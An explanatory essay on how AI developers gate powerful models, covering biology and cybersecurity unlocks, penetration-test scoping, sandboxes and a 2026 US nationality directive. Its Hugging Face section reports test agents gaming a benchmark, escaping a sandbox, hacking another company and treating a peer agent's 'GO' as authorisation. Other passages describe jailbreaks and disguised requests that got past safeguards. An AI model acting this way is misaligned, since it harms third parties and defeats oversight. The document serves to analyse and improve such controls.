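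Anthropic had expected many false positives, but said the alternative was to hold Fable back from everyone for weeks or months while it refined the classifier. Programmers and lawyers lost little from the block and biologists still had Opus, so this is a fair defence of a temporary block, though it would be a poor defence of a permanent one.

The 85% cut in biology blocks mentioned earlier came on 7 August, and Anthropic measured it in its own tests. Anthropic had rewritten the classifier's "constitution", the rules for which content to block, and described harmless uses in much more detail. Internal and outside experts commented on the rules. Anthropic then used the rules to produce new training data and retrained the classifier.

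The 85% figure measures the drop in fallbacks, not the share of harmless requests that Fable still blocks. If the old classifier had stopped 1,000 biology requests, the new one would stop about 150, and those could all come from legitimate scientists. The people who gained were mostly students, clinicians and patients with a laboratory result to interpret. Anthropic said Fable was still not usable for professional biology research or drug development, because dual-use work, including molecular design, went to an Opus model, by then Opus 5.

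Three weeks later, Anthropic offered 10,000 free or discounted subscriptions to scientists who verified that they led a laboratory, or held an equivalent post, at an academic or nonprofit institution. Those in biology and chemistry still got only Opus models for their professional work. Anthropic had verified their identity and employment, which is much of what a trusted access programme requires, but evidently considered this too little evidence to unlock restricted capabilities.

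### Who can join Anthropic's programme

Anthropic worked with the US government to develop its planned access programme for biologists and had enrolled the first participants by late August. In September, R&D World described the Life Sciences Verification Program as invitation-only, for selected US organisations.

As of November 2026, life sciences researchers can apply for advanced capabilities through Anthropic's programme, which covers Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models. Anthropic describes Mythos 5.2 as available to "vetted organizations", so a scientist probably needs an employer that can pass the check. In June, Anthropic planned to remove biology and chemistry safeguards completely, but it now promises a refined, more permissive set.

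Including Opus and Sonnet matters because the cheaper models are catching up. Anthropic gave several models 24 hours each to design proteins that bind to a chosen target, a common step in drug discovery. Mythos 5.2 scored 85.1%. Opus 5.5 scored 82.6% with its safeguards off, more than the 79.1% scored by Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic had restricted to vetted organisations. If a programme unlocked only the top model, approved scientists would still face unnecessary blocks on a model that is nearly as good. Opus is also a less reassuring fallback now that its abilities are so close to those of the top model.

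Approved users give up some privacy. Anthropic keeps data from Mythos models for 30 days by default to look for misuse. Drug companies may dislike this, because their prompts can contain unpatented molecules. A planned alternative, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, would run the automated monitoring on data stored in the customer's own systems. Until that is available, Anthropic lets eligible cyber customers with existing zero-data-retention agreements keep those terms for Mythos 5.2, but it mentions no such exception for biologists. There is a good reason for the difference, since slow-moving biological misuse may be visible only across many requests.

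### What the novice trial found

How strict these access controls should be depends on how much a model helps someone cause harm. For years, the evidence came mainly from written tests. In 2025, Anthropic combined knowledge questions with expert reviews and trials in which people planned how to acquire a biological weapon. It couldn't rule out that Claude Opus 4 would give meaningful help, so it released the model under stricter safeguards as a precaution. That decision left open whether the help would be useful in a laboratory.

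Written tests have since become less informative. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* shows that models have approached perfect scores on most published multiple-choice tests, well above human experts. If every new model passes a test, the results can't be used to tell a dangerous model from a harmless earlier one. Correct answers also don't establish that a person could do practical lab work with a model's help, such as keeping a cell culture alive.

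In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 novices to carry out tasks in a physical laboratory with either AI models from mid-2025 or the internet alone. The tasks modelled a viral reverse genetics workflow, in which scientists produce a virus from its genetic sequence. In the AI group, 5.2% of participants completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% in the internet-only group. The difference was not statistically significant.

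These percentages correspond to about four people in one group and five in the other, so the trial can't exclude a moderate effect. A rough 95% confidence interval runs from 9 percentage points worse with AI to 6 points better, and a 6-point gain would nearly double the completion rate. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, most clearly in cell culture, where 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without (P = 0.059). Hong and colleagues estimated that AI multiplied success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

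The trial is still the best evidence that a chatbot alone does not give a beginner a virologist's skills. Most participants failed whether or not they had one. But the models used were more than a year old by December 2026, and some of the novices' problems, such as poor laboratory technique, would not hold back a professional.

A simple model shows why this matters. Let d be the chance that a project's design would work, and l the chance that the person can carry it out in the laboratory. The chance of success is then

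d × l.

As an invented example, suppose an AI raises d from 10% to 50%. For a novice with an l of 6%, close to the completion rates in the trial, the chance of success rises from 0.6% to 3%. For an expert with an l of 80%, it rises from 8% to 40%. Both become five times as likely to succeed, but the expert gains 32 percentage points and the novice 2.4. A trial that sets novices fixed laboratory tasks measures l and can't detect the change in d. Because biology programmes admit experts, the trial is better evidence about the default lock than about the risk of unlocking.

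### Evidence about experts and newer models

The evidence on design is more worrying. Before it launched Fable 5, Anthropic tested its models' ability to predict how a genetic change would affect the assembly of an adeno-associated virus's outer shell. Doctors use these viruses to deliver gene therapies. Dyno Therapeutics supplied unpublished candidates, so the models couldn't have memorised the answers. The Mythos-class models outperformed sophisticated protein language models, which specialise in amino acid sequences, although Anthropic had not explicitly trained them for the task.

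As Anthropic acknowledges, shell assembly is the simplest viral trait to predict in this setting. Predicting it correctly is also much easier than producing a working virus. The result still matters for gating because it shows that a developer can create a specialised biology capability unintentionally, and may discover it only by running the right test.

*Five Things* describes a comparison that bears more directly on professionals. General biologists who worked with Mythos matched the scores of specialists in the relevant subfield. They finished in 16 hours what would have taken an estimated 72.5 working days, which is about 36 times as fast, assuming eight-hour days. The work was analysis, so the comparison does not show that Mythos speeds up physical experiments, but it suggests that the model can replace expertise a team lacks. That would be very useful to a hostile programme with good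 laboratories and a shortage of specialists.

SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* finds a clear rise in biological capability across generations of models, on tests that include troubleshooting experiments and writing code for laboratory machines. Some newer models score below older ones in the same family because their safeguards block the questions. These lower scores don't measure how well the models would perform for a vetted user once the refusals are removed.

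By August 2026, Anthropic had concluded that Fable 5 could give a malicious actor significant help that was not available elsewhere. That month, Anthropic revised its threshold for models that could help develop novel biological and chemical weapons in its *Risk Report* (2026). According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the company judged in November that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed this threshold. Mowshowitz agreed but doubted that such tests would catch a sudden jump in advance. Anthropic already treats Opus 5.5 as reaching a lower threshold, for weapons that are not novel.

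Such assessments usually cover the service that the general public gets. GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* says that developers pay less consistent attention to trusted access programmes, even though these can materially change a model's risks. It recommends evaluating them separately. This seems clearly right, because a trained virologist using an unlocked model is the most capable combination a developer offers, and neither a novice trial nor a test of the public version measures it.

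Experts who hide their purpose are already a practical problem. In September 2026, the Tom's Guide article *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research* reported that Claude had received requests through a platform serving many life scientists, including virologists with ties to civilian and military institutions. The researchers disguised the purpose of their work to avoid the safeguards, and one reportedly wanted help with a grant proposal for genetically modifying chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus. Whatever the researchers intended, they had the qualifications and affiliations that a biology programme looks for. Vetting the platform would also have revealed little about its individual users.

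### Managed access to biological design tools

Besides general models, biologists use specialised tools that predict how a protein folds, propose a new enzyme or generate stretches of DNA. Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models* lists 1,196 AI models in biology. Many such tools are free to download, often from university groups that want other scientists to check and adapt their work.

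Filtering by content is even harder for biology models than for chatbots. A protein design tool may receive no written request that reveals the user's purpose, and its output may be a string of letters for amino acids. To judge whether the protein is dangerous, a filter has to predict what it does in the body. *Know Your Scientist* (2026) argues that current systems can't do this reliably, so providers should instead judge whether to trust the user. The proposal borrows from banks' know-your-customer checks.

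A university could confirm that a scientist works there and take responsibility for the account, and the provider could compare the scientist's designs with the declared project. A request for hundreds of variants of a toxin would stand out in an account registered for industrial enzymes. This approach uses existing institutional oversight and doesn't require a reliable way to predict a protein's function from its sequence. Monitoring still partly depends on predicting function, however, because the provider has to recognise that a sequence resembles a toxin. A design that resembles nothing known would pass unless the user's other behaviour raised suspicion.

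The larger difficulty is that managed access requires someone to host the tool, because nobody can add an identity check to copies that thousands of people have already downloaded. If an open tool produces designs of the same quality, restricting a hosted one prevents almost no harm and still slows down legitimate users. The proposal is therefore strongest for new tools that are clearly better than the open ones at something dangerous, such as changing which cells a virus can enter.

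Someone would have to identify those tools. Epoch AI gave only 72 of its 1,196 entries a dedicated manual review. It also checked by hand every entry it recorded as having safeguards, and relied on AI assistance alone to annotate the rest. Assessing a model's danger is much harder than describing it, so controlling access to each model separately is unrealistic. University groups also rarely have the staff to vet users or the money to run a secure service for years. A national laboratory or a public funder could host the riskiest tools for them, but scientists would then lose some of their freedom to modify the tools, and that freedom is what makes open release useful.

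Developers can also leave dangerous material out of the version they publish. The training data for Evo 2, an open DNA model released in 2025, excludes the genomes of viruses that infect humans, other animals and plants. A developer could publish a model like this and let verified laboratories use a version trained on the viral data through a server. As with any published model, though, a skilled user could train the public version further on the missing data.

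Until recently, open tools were hard to use well without considerable expertise. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5, using protein design tools without human help, matched or beat skilled human operators. It chose the binding sites, selected and ran the tools, and recovered from failures. Nine of the study's 14 targets yielded strong drug candidates. Physical work is still needed, but NTI's *AIxBio Horizon Scan Spring 2026* (2026) finds that current efforts aim to shorten the cycle of designing, building, testing and learning from results.

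Restricting access to a general model therefore also limits what most people can do with open design tools. OpenAI, for example, offers everyone a free plugin that connects its mainline models to more than 50 biological databases and tools, but gives only vetted organisations access to the model that is best at using them.

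## Verifying the task: sandboxes, authorised targets and limited products

Approving a scientist or a penetration tester doesn't limit them to using the unlocked model for the work they described. A tester with permission to attack one company's server can target another company's from the same account, with an otherwise identical prompt. Developers therefore try to limit the unlock to a specific task as well as a specific person. Software enforces some of these conditions, and the rest depend on users keeping their promises.

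In a hypothetical case, a hospital hires a security firm to test its patient portal. The contract runs for two weeks and covers two servers. It excludes a third server on the same network, which carries data from bedside monitors. The firm has already passed the vetting for simulated attacks, and five of its testers will do the job. A control that ties the unlock to this job should keep the testers from attacking the third server, by mistake or on purpose.

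### Switches for projects and requests

At a large organisation, approval takes effect only once an administrator turns Daybreak on for particular people or projects. OpenAI tells new members that only an owner of the whole developer account can turn it on for a project, and that the account's default project is never eligible. Anthropic assigns access to roles or to separate workspaces and also excludes the default workspace, presumably because unsorted traffic ends up there.

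At the finest level of control, a program can request Blue, Red or the standard safeguards each time it calls the model. When a request omitted this setting, OpenAI's older models used the loosest tier available to the project, but models from GPT-6.1 Terra onwards use the standard safeguards. A programmer who forgets the setting now gets an unexpected refusal, which is annoying but much safer than unlocking a model for work that doesn't need it.

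For the hospital job, the firm can create a workspace for its five testers and leave everyone else under the default lock. The software then verifies that each unlocked request comes through that workspace, but not that it concerns the hospital. A tester who wants to attack the third server, or a bank in another country, can send those requests from the same unlocked workspace. The firm may also use one workspace for all its clients, since neither company requires a new one for each job.

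Switches are therefore best at preventing accidents, such as an unlocked model ending up behind a public chatbot. They do little against a dishonest insider, or a thief who has taken over a tester's account and can turn on the same settings.

### Addresses, networks and devices

OpenAI checks that requests to GPT-6 Cyber come from approved network addresses, which stops a thief who copies a tester's API key from using it at home. But the check doesn't show where the resulting attack goes. It may not identify the exact sender either, because everyone in an office often shares one outgoing address.

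Outbound network controls come closest to a technical limit on targets. The firm could run the model's tools on a machine whose firewall allows connections only to the two servers in the contract. Any attempt to connect to the third server would then fail, however the tester had worded the request.

The firm configures that firewall itself, though, and Anthropic relies on the firm's signed statement that outbound controls exist. Anthropic's published requirements don't specify which destinations the controls must block or tell the firm to revise its list for each client. A firm could therefore sign the statement truthfully while using one permissive list for all its work.

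Anthropic also relies on an attestation that the firm controls the devices its testers use. A managed laptop can keep out malware and record files that leave it, which helps against carelessness and some theft. But a tester who has read a short exploit on the firm's laptop can retype it on their own computer, where none of the firm's controls apply. Network and device limits restrict the commands the model runs as an agent much more than they restrict what people do with its answers.

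### Sandboxes for security work

A sandbox is an isolated environment where a program can run without reaching real systems. When OpenAI launched the Blue and Red tiers, it advised customers to run security work in a sandbox, away from sensitive production systems and the open internet, and to test the sandbox's boundaries regularly. It also recommended listing the authorised systems and actions in a permission profile, which the software can enforce. Finally, it recommended turning on "auto-review", in which a second model checks any action that needs extra permissions and can block it before it takes effect.

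These measures would greatly help a careless tester, but OpenAI only recommends them. It controls access through identity checks, account security, monitoring, restrictions on use and legal attestations, so a customer who ignores the advice about sandboxes can keep an unlocked model. Organisations can also write their own auto-review policy. A hospital with unusual equipment needs that freedom, but a dishonest customer could use it to write a very lenient policy.

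A developer would find it difficult to require a sandbox while the sandbox runs on the customer's machines. The developer sees only the commands and results that pass through the model, and a customer can give a live server the name of a practice one. A developer could check isolation properly if it hosted the sandbox, but security firms may be reluctant to upload their clients' systems.

A tester also can't complete a penetration test inside a sandbox. The firm can build a copy of the patient portal, look for flaws in it and develop an exploit without endangering anyone. But the hospital is paying to find out whether the real portal withstands an attack, and the copy may differ from it in a setting that matters. A developer could reasonably unlock exploit development inside a verified sandbox and require more evidence before allowing any live use. In OpenAI's demonstration with the React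 flaw, GPT-5.5 applied roughly the same distinction, but it relied on the request, without any check on the environment.

### Who checks the target

The hospital gives the firm a signed letter with the addresses of the two servers and the dates of the test. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI routinely asks to see such letters. Anthropic may have looked at a redacted contract from an earlier job when the firm applied. OpenAI makes customers responsible for staying within their approved scope, and its abuse policy covers actions "in excess of granted authorization". That includes an attack on the third server, but nobody at OpenAI knows that the contract excludes that server.

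OpenAI may not learn the target even when a tester complains about a blocked request. In August, OpenAI told customers to send support a brief, redacted description of the task and to leave out exploit targets unless asked. This protects the hospital's secrets, but support staff may then judge whether a request was legitimate without knowing whose server it concerned.

Neither company's published rules include a technical check of a penetration tester's authority over a target, though both companies run technical checks on related things. The cloud version of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, works only with code stored on the hosting service GitHub, and OpenAI requires the administrator who sets it up to have access to the organisation's repositories there. This establishes access to the code but not ownership of it. The attacker described at the beginning, who copies another company's program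 and calls it "my code", could put the copy in their own repository.

Anthropic's check on cloud customers comes closer. An organisation that uses Claude through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud has to complete a setup step inside its cloud account, so that Anthropic can verify that the applicant administers that account. This step is meant to identify the account that will receive the unlock, but a similar one could establish control over a target. Companies that issue security certificates for websites have long checked control this way, by asking the applicant to put a random code on the site or in its domain name records and then looking for it.

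A developer could give the hospital a code that expires when the contract does, and the model's tools could refuse to touch any address without one. The firm's testers would then be unable to attack the third server through the model, even if they mistyped an address or lied about their permission. Such a check has limits:

- The developer can't look for a code on an internal server that it can't reach.
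- Control of a website doesn't give anyone the right to attack the company that hosts it.
- An intruder who already controls a hacked server could post the code too.
- The tester could still copy the exploit and use it elsewhere.

Even with those limits, a check that covered only public websites would be clearly better than an attestation. Developers currently verify a tester's authority to test the target less than any other claim, although it is the claim a penetration test most depends on.

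### Selling the findings instead of the model

A developer can avoid much of this problem by not giving customers direct access to the model. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) explains that the riskiest behaviour occurs when a user has direct access and can steer the model towards harm. The risk is much lower if users can receive only a specific output, such as a patch or a security alert.

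Claude Security, Anthropic's own product of this kind, began running on Mythos 5 in August 2026. A customer with an Enterprise plan selects a code repository, and Mythos searches it in the background. The customer gets a list of flaws, each with a category, ratings for severity and confidence, and a suggested fix. A person has to approve every patch. To work on a fix interactively, customers use the models their organisation already has, so the scan gives them no other access to Mythos.

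The interface prevents customers from asking for an exploit, whether or not they are honest. Anthropic describes the product as scanning "code you own", but ownership is harder to enforce. A dishonest customer who submitted somebody else's code would get a list of its weaknesses, but would still have to turn one into an attack, the stage at which Opus 4.8 fell furthest behind Mythos 5 in the tests described earlier. A limited product therefore withholds the most dangerous part of the work, though an expert may be able to do that part without a model.

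The interface doesn't completely separate the customer from the model either, because Mythos reads the code the customer submits, and that code can contain text written to influence the model. Anthropic says it and its partners have measures to keep the model within its intended task.

Other companies can also build on Anthropic's unlocked models. Anthropic divides what they offer into three types:

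| Type | What the customer can do | Availability |
|---|---|---|
| Managed service | Receive finished work that the provider's staff have reviewed | Open to applications |
| Constrained product | Use a defensive tool without directing the model or seeing its raw output | Open to applications for Defense Access, with data retention |
| Unconstrained product | Prompt the model, or use any other customer-facing product | Not yet available |

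The hospital test is a managed service. The firm has to tell Anthropic how the service runs, who operates the model and what clients receive. It also names a security contact and a company officer who signs off on the application. Anthropic aims to decide in about a week. The approval covers the service, so Anthropic doesn't examine the hospital or the firm's next client. A firm that serves customers without this approval breaks the programme's terms and can be removed.

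OpenAI has a similar arrangement. It forbids ordinary Daybreak members from using their access for outside customers, including for "externally offered security services". The firm would have to join the partner programme described in OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026), whose members include Accenture, IBM, CrowdStrike and Cloudflare. Partners can use Blue or Red in their products and services, but they can't pass access on to customers. OpenAI says that safeguards "can include" defined testing scopes, logging and human oversight, depending on the work, which is much vaguer than Anthropic's three types.

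In both schemes the hospital can't misuse the model because it has no access to it, but the five testers have as much freedom as before. The firm also has to check that whoever orders a test has the authority to do so. If a criminal posed as the hospital's head of security and ordered a test, honest testers might attack the hospital and give the criminal a list of its weaknesses. Security firms faced this risk long before AI, so they have practice in checking who authorised a test. That is a good reason to give them the task, but they also earn money from every client they accept.

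### The attack on Hugging Face

The controls so far are mostly meant to restrain people, but in July 2026, AI models under test at OpenAI broke out of their sandbox and attacked a company that nobody had told them to attack.

OpenAI ran ExploitGym, a test of building exploits, on GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research model that it never intended to release. In its first disclosure, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) said it had reduced cyber refusals and left out the production classifiers to measure the models' maximum capability. The sandbox had no direct internet connection, but the models could install software through an internal service.

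From 8 July, agents running on these models used previously unknown flaws in that service to reach the internet. They were looking for the answers to the test and inferred that Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, might have them. Between 11 and 13 July, they broke into part of its systems. According to OpenAI's technical report, they ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories. The research model did most of this, but GPT-5.6 Sol also took part.

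The agents were cheating on the test, and OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes much of their persistence to tasks they could not solve. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. These 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on an improvised message board, where they shared discoveries and divided up the work. Most agents already had the answer the test required but kept going because they wrongly believed that the grader would also check how they had found it.

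Some agents recognised that they were exceeding their task. One paused, reasoning that it should not harm real infrastructure, but continued after another agent posted "GO" on the message board, which it treated as authorisation. OpenAI had given no such permission. In a penetration test, where the model relies on the user's word about what it may attack, a message from another agent could lead it to treat the third server as a permitted target, even though neither the hospital nor the testers had decided to include it. OpenAI has since started building training environments that teach models to distrust unauthorised instructions.

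About 700 agents attacked Hugging Face over six days, and about 1,200 exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). These figures come from an outside review by the research organisations METR and Redwood Research. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI had asked them to look only at events from 7 to 13 July. That period excludes the early warnings and most of a later intrusion, from 13 to 19 July, in which agents gained control of a research cluster at OpenAI.

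The early warnings matter because OpenAI staff had seen them. In late May, a team noticed message-board activity and forbidden internet access. On 27 June, a security alert led staff to the ExploitGym run, and on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it. The agents then overloaded the internal service, which failed on 4 July. OpenAI repaired it and resumed the tests on 7 July, a day before the agents escaped again.

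Hugging Face detected and contained the attack itself. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes unauthorised access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, with no sign of tampering with the public models the company hosts. Staff first tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, but the models blocked the logs because the logs were full of real attack commands. They switched to GLM-5.2, a model with downloadable weights, and ran it on their own machines to examine more than 17,000 recorded events. OpenAI later added the company to its access programme. Defenders should apply for an unlock before they need it, since even Anthropic's two-day target for its entry tier is slow during a weekend break-in.

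Booth (2026), in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*, considered the breach serious but said its immediate consequences were limited, and warned that similar behaviour inside a hospital or power grid could have been much worse. An authorised penetration test may put an unlocked model inside the network of a hospital or power grid.

### What OpenAI says would have stopped it

On 1 September, OpenAI said that retrospective testing led it to believe that the production safeguards in place at the time would have prevented the incident. It said that its classifiers would have flagged the ExploitGym work as unsafe, and that the instructions and software that surround its models in production can reduce attempts to compromise nearby systems more than a hundredfold. It also said that Auto-review would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run that it checked.

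This is reassuring about ordinary customers, who have all these protections, but less so about approved testers. The classifiers would have flagged the test because it consisted of exploit development, which Daybreak Red is meant to allow. OpenAI recommends auto-review to testers but doesn't require it, and a firm that connects its own software to the model can write its own instructions. A tester with an unlocked model, a very hard target and a homemade sandbox may therefore have a setup closer to OpenAI's in July than to an ordinary customer's.

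A hundredfold reduction may also be too small when hundreds of agents are running. OpenAI built a test from the hardest ExploitGym tasks and planted tempting targets in the surrounding system. GPT-5.6 Sol, without production safeguards, went after them in 56% of trials. If production settings cut that rate to 0.56%, about four agents out of 700 would still try:

700 × 0.0056 ≈ 3.9.

In July, agents shared what they found, so one agent's success could help many others. GPT-6 Astra made no such attempts in the same test. This is a large improvement, but OpenAI designed the test around a failure it had already studied, and the next failure may be different.

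OpenAI also relies on monitors that read a model's written reasoning, but it had not run them on these evaluations. It says its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. That seems plausible, but someone would still have had to act on the alert, and in June the staff on call let the run continue.

### Containing the model as well as the user

OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the research model and paused some training of new models for two weeks. It is now building sandboxes with two separate layers of network isolation, one around each sandbox and another around the wider cluster, so that a single flaw should not open a path to the internet. It is also restricting or replacing the supporting services that agents can reach from inside.

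OpenAI made it compulsory to monitor the models' reasoning during training and tests that involve tools and models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. It expects staff to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that one of the most severe alerts is false. It is also working on a way to stop tests automatically when nobody responds to an alert.

These changes apply to OpenAI's own research. For customers, the main change is a monitor, released with Astra, that checks the model's reasoning and actions and stops actions that may be unauthorised. If a program is calling the model directly, the task ends. In ChatGPT or Codex, OpenAI may ask the user to review the action before it continues. In the hospital test, the monitor could catch an agent that moves from the portal to the third server without being told to. It would pause the work and might ask the tester whether to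 go on. A careful tester would check the contract and say no, but a careless or dishonest one could approve the action without OpenAI having seen the hospital's letter.

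## Restricting access by location and nationality

Developers and governments also restrict powerful models by geography. These rules can depend on any of four facts that people often treat as the same thing: where the user's device is, where the user lives, what their nationality is, and who owns the company they work for.

Suppose an engineer with an Indian passport lives in Berlin, works for a Chinese-owned software company in Singapore, and is visiting Chicago on business. Geofencing, which allows or refuses a service according to the user's location, would treat the engineer like any other user in the United States. A rule that Anthropic announced in 2025 would shut them out because a Chinese group owns their employer, and an order that the US government issued in June 2026 would have shut them out because of their passport. If the engineer moved to a German-owned company, Anthropic's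 rule would no longer exclude them, but the government's order still would have.

### Evidence for each fact

| Fact | Usual evidence | Common ways it misleads |
|---|---|---|
| Where the device is | IP address | The traffic passes through a server in another country |
| Where the person lives | Payment card and billing address | The card belongs to an employer, a friend or a previous home |
| Nationality | Passport or national identity card | The holder has a second nationality, or the document is forged |
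| Who owns the employer | Company registers and filings | Shell companies stand between the firm and its real owner |

An IP address, the number that tells other computers where to send their replies, is the easiest of these to check because every request carries one. Databases match blocks of addresses to countries, usually correctly when nobody is disguising their location. But a virtual private network (VPN) passes a user's traffic through a server elsewhere, so the AI service receives that server's address. A geofence can therefore admit a Shanghai resident who uses a VPN while blocking a German tourist there who doesn't. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* groups address lookups with methods that are probably good enough against people who greatly fear detection, but not against anyone with a moderate incentive to cheat.

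Payment details are better evidence of residence, since a card number identifies the bank that issued the card, and banks usually ask for a home address. They are weak evidence of nationality, because millions of people bank in a country where they are not citizens. Free accounts have no payment details, and a business account's details show only where the business banks.

A passport is the best evidence of nationality, but it can't show that its holder has no other nationality. A service that admits only US citizens can therefore rely on a genuine US passport, but if a service excludes citizens of one country, a dual national can get in by showing their other passport. A driving licence is little help with either rule, since many governments issue licences to foreign residents.

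Ownership is the hardest of the four to establish. Exporters of AI chips face the same problem, and *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes how buyers hide behind shell companies and other intermediaries. Exporters can use software that searches corporate filings for links to restricted companies. Avellar and Grunewald rate these searches as moderately effective for screening buyers before a sale, but unsuitable for continuous monitoring. An AI developer provides an ongoing service, and a customer that passed the check in January may have a new owner by June while still using it.

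### Country lists and the ownership rule

The oldest geographical restriction on hosted models is a list of supported countries. By September 2025, companies based in China, Russia, North Korea and Iran had no access to Anthropic's commercial services, RTÉ reported. OpenAI's products were also unavailable in China, according to Free Malaysia Today's *US AI giant Anthropic bars Chinese-owned entities* (2025). A developer can enforce such a list fairly easily by checking IP addresses and billing details, at least against users who don't try to hide their location.

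Location checks also miss subsidiaries. A Chinese company can set up a firm in Singapore with a local office, bank account and staff, and that firm will pass every location check without lying. The Decoder's *Anthropic bans companies majority controlled by China, Russia, Iran and North Korea* cites a Financial Times report that Chinese companies were setting up a growing number of subsidiaries in Singapore to acquire US technology.

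Anthropic responded on 4 September 2025 with *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025), which bars companies whose owners control them from an unsupported region, wherever the companies operate. This includes any entity more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in such regions. The announcement was still on Anthropic's website in July 2026.

The threshold looks precise, but indirect ownership complicates it. Suppose a Chinese company owns 60% of a holding company in Singapore, which in turn owns 60% of a software firm. Multiplying the shares gives the Chinese company an interest of

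0.60 × 0.60 = 0.36,

or 36%, which is below the threshold. But the Chinese company controls the holding company, and the holding company controls the software firm, so there is a majority at each step. The announcement gives no method for the calculation. Its broader wording about control would cover the software firm either way, and might also cover a company in which a Chinese investor holds 40% and appoints most of the board. That is sensible, since influence doesn't begin at 50%, but it requires Anthropic to judge who really controls a company, which is harder than reading a percentage from a register.

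Anthropic mainly argued that countries like China can legally compel companies to share data or cooperate with intelligence services, and that a foreign subsidiary can't easily resist. It also worried that such firms would use its models to train competing ones. If the danger is compulsion through the parent company, ownership is a better test than location, but still a crude one. The rule excludes a Swedish engineer at a Swedish carmaker with a Chinese majority owner, but not a Chinese intelligence agent at a German firm. It also doesn't address customers who buy access through resellers. An Anthropic executive put the lost revenue in "the low hundreds of millions of dollars", according to Semafor's *Anthropic blocks sales of AI to Chinese firms* (2025).

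Country rules work best when they apply to organisations that the developer is already vetting. OpenAI at first limited GPT-Rosalind to US enterprise customers, and it could check that condition along with its other requirements. By contrast, in June 2026 the US government imposed a nationality rule on a model that anyone could sign up for.

### The June 2026 directive

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June, and Amazon researchers soon reported the bypass of Fable's safeguards described earlier. SiliconANGLE's *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, called Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and other officials about the bypass. David Sacks, co-chair of the president's council of science and technology advisers, said the White House had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario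 Amodei, to patch or withdraw Fable, and that Amodei had declined.

On Friday 12 June 2026, a US export control directive required Anthropic to suspend all access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 by foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the directive gave no specific details of the national security concern. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent it. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, calls it the first known use of US export controls against a particular frontier model.

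The directive took effect immediately, and Anthropic could not reliably verify nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone, including US citizens. Its other models, such as Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available.

A narrower response would have been very difficult. Anthropic could have blocked foreign IP addresses within hours, but the directive also covered foreigners living in the US. If 6% of a million users in the US were foreign nationals, blocking foreign addresses would have left 60,000 prohibited users connected. Passport checks that caught 99% of those users would still have missed 600, and the directive allowed none.

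Many users also had no direct relationship with Anthropic. Other companies had built Fable into their own products and internal tools, so a request might come from an employee of one of Anthropic's customers, or from someone that customer served. Greenberg Traurig warned these companies about "deemed exports", a legal term for giving a foreign national access to controlled technology inside the US. A company could make a deemed export without noticing if its software automatically sent a foreign employee's request to Fable.

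The order depended on users' nationality, which Anthropic couldn't check for most of them. When a company doesn't know whether a ban covers someone, it has to either serve them and risk breaking the law, or turn them away and risk excluding someone the ban doesn't cover. Anthropic knew the nationality of almost none of its users and had no time to collect evidence, so the ban on foreigners ended up applying to everyone. A government that wants a nationality rule to affect only foreigners has to allow time for identity checks or base the rule on something companies already know.

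### The case for and against the order

The government had reason to worry. Fable's classifiers were almost the only thing keeping the public from using Mythos's cyber capabilities, and there was another warning besides the Amazon report that they might fail. On 9 June, Xander Davies of the UK's AISI wrote that his team had made "substantial progress" towards a universal jailbreak of Fable. SiliconANGLE reported that within a few hours of getting access, the team had a method that got malicious answers to single questions, and that after two more days the method sometimes worked for several steps of a longer task. An official who had just heard from Amazon's chief executive couldn't be sure that the latest bypass was minor, and waiting to find out might have been harmful.

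Anthropic had also emphasized the danger in its own announcements. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) quotes the cybersecurity researcher Peter Girnus, who said that if a company keeps describing its product as a munition, "eventually a government takes you at your word".

Anthropic objected that the report showed only a narrow bypass, which had uncovered a few minor, already known flaws. It had always said perfect resistance to jailbreaks was probably impossible, and argued that withdrawing models over findings like this would "essentially halt all new model deployments" across the industry. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted the law to set out a transparent, fair process based on technical facts.

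The complaint about process is convincing. A company that receives a letter without details doesn't know what to fix, and Anthropic said officials had described the bypass to it only verbally. Anthropic's technical claim was harder to accept at first because the company was judging its own product, but later evidence supported it. Anthropic's later tests found that weaker models could do the same things. The Commerce Department's AI testing centre, CAISI, also tested Fable's old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that both were extraordinarily strong.

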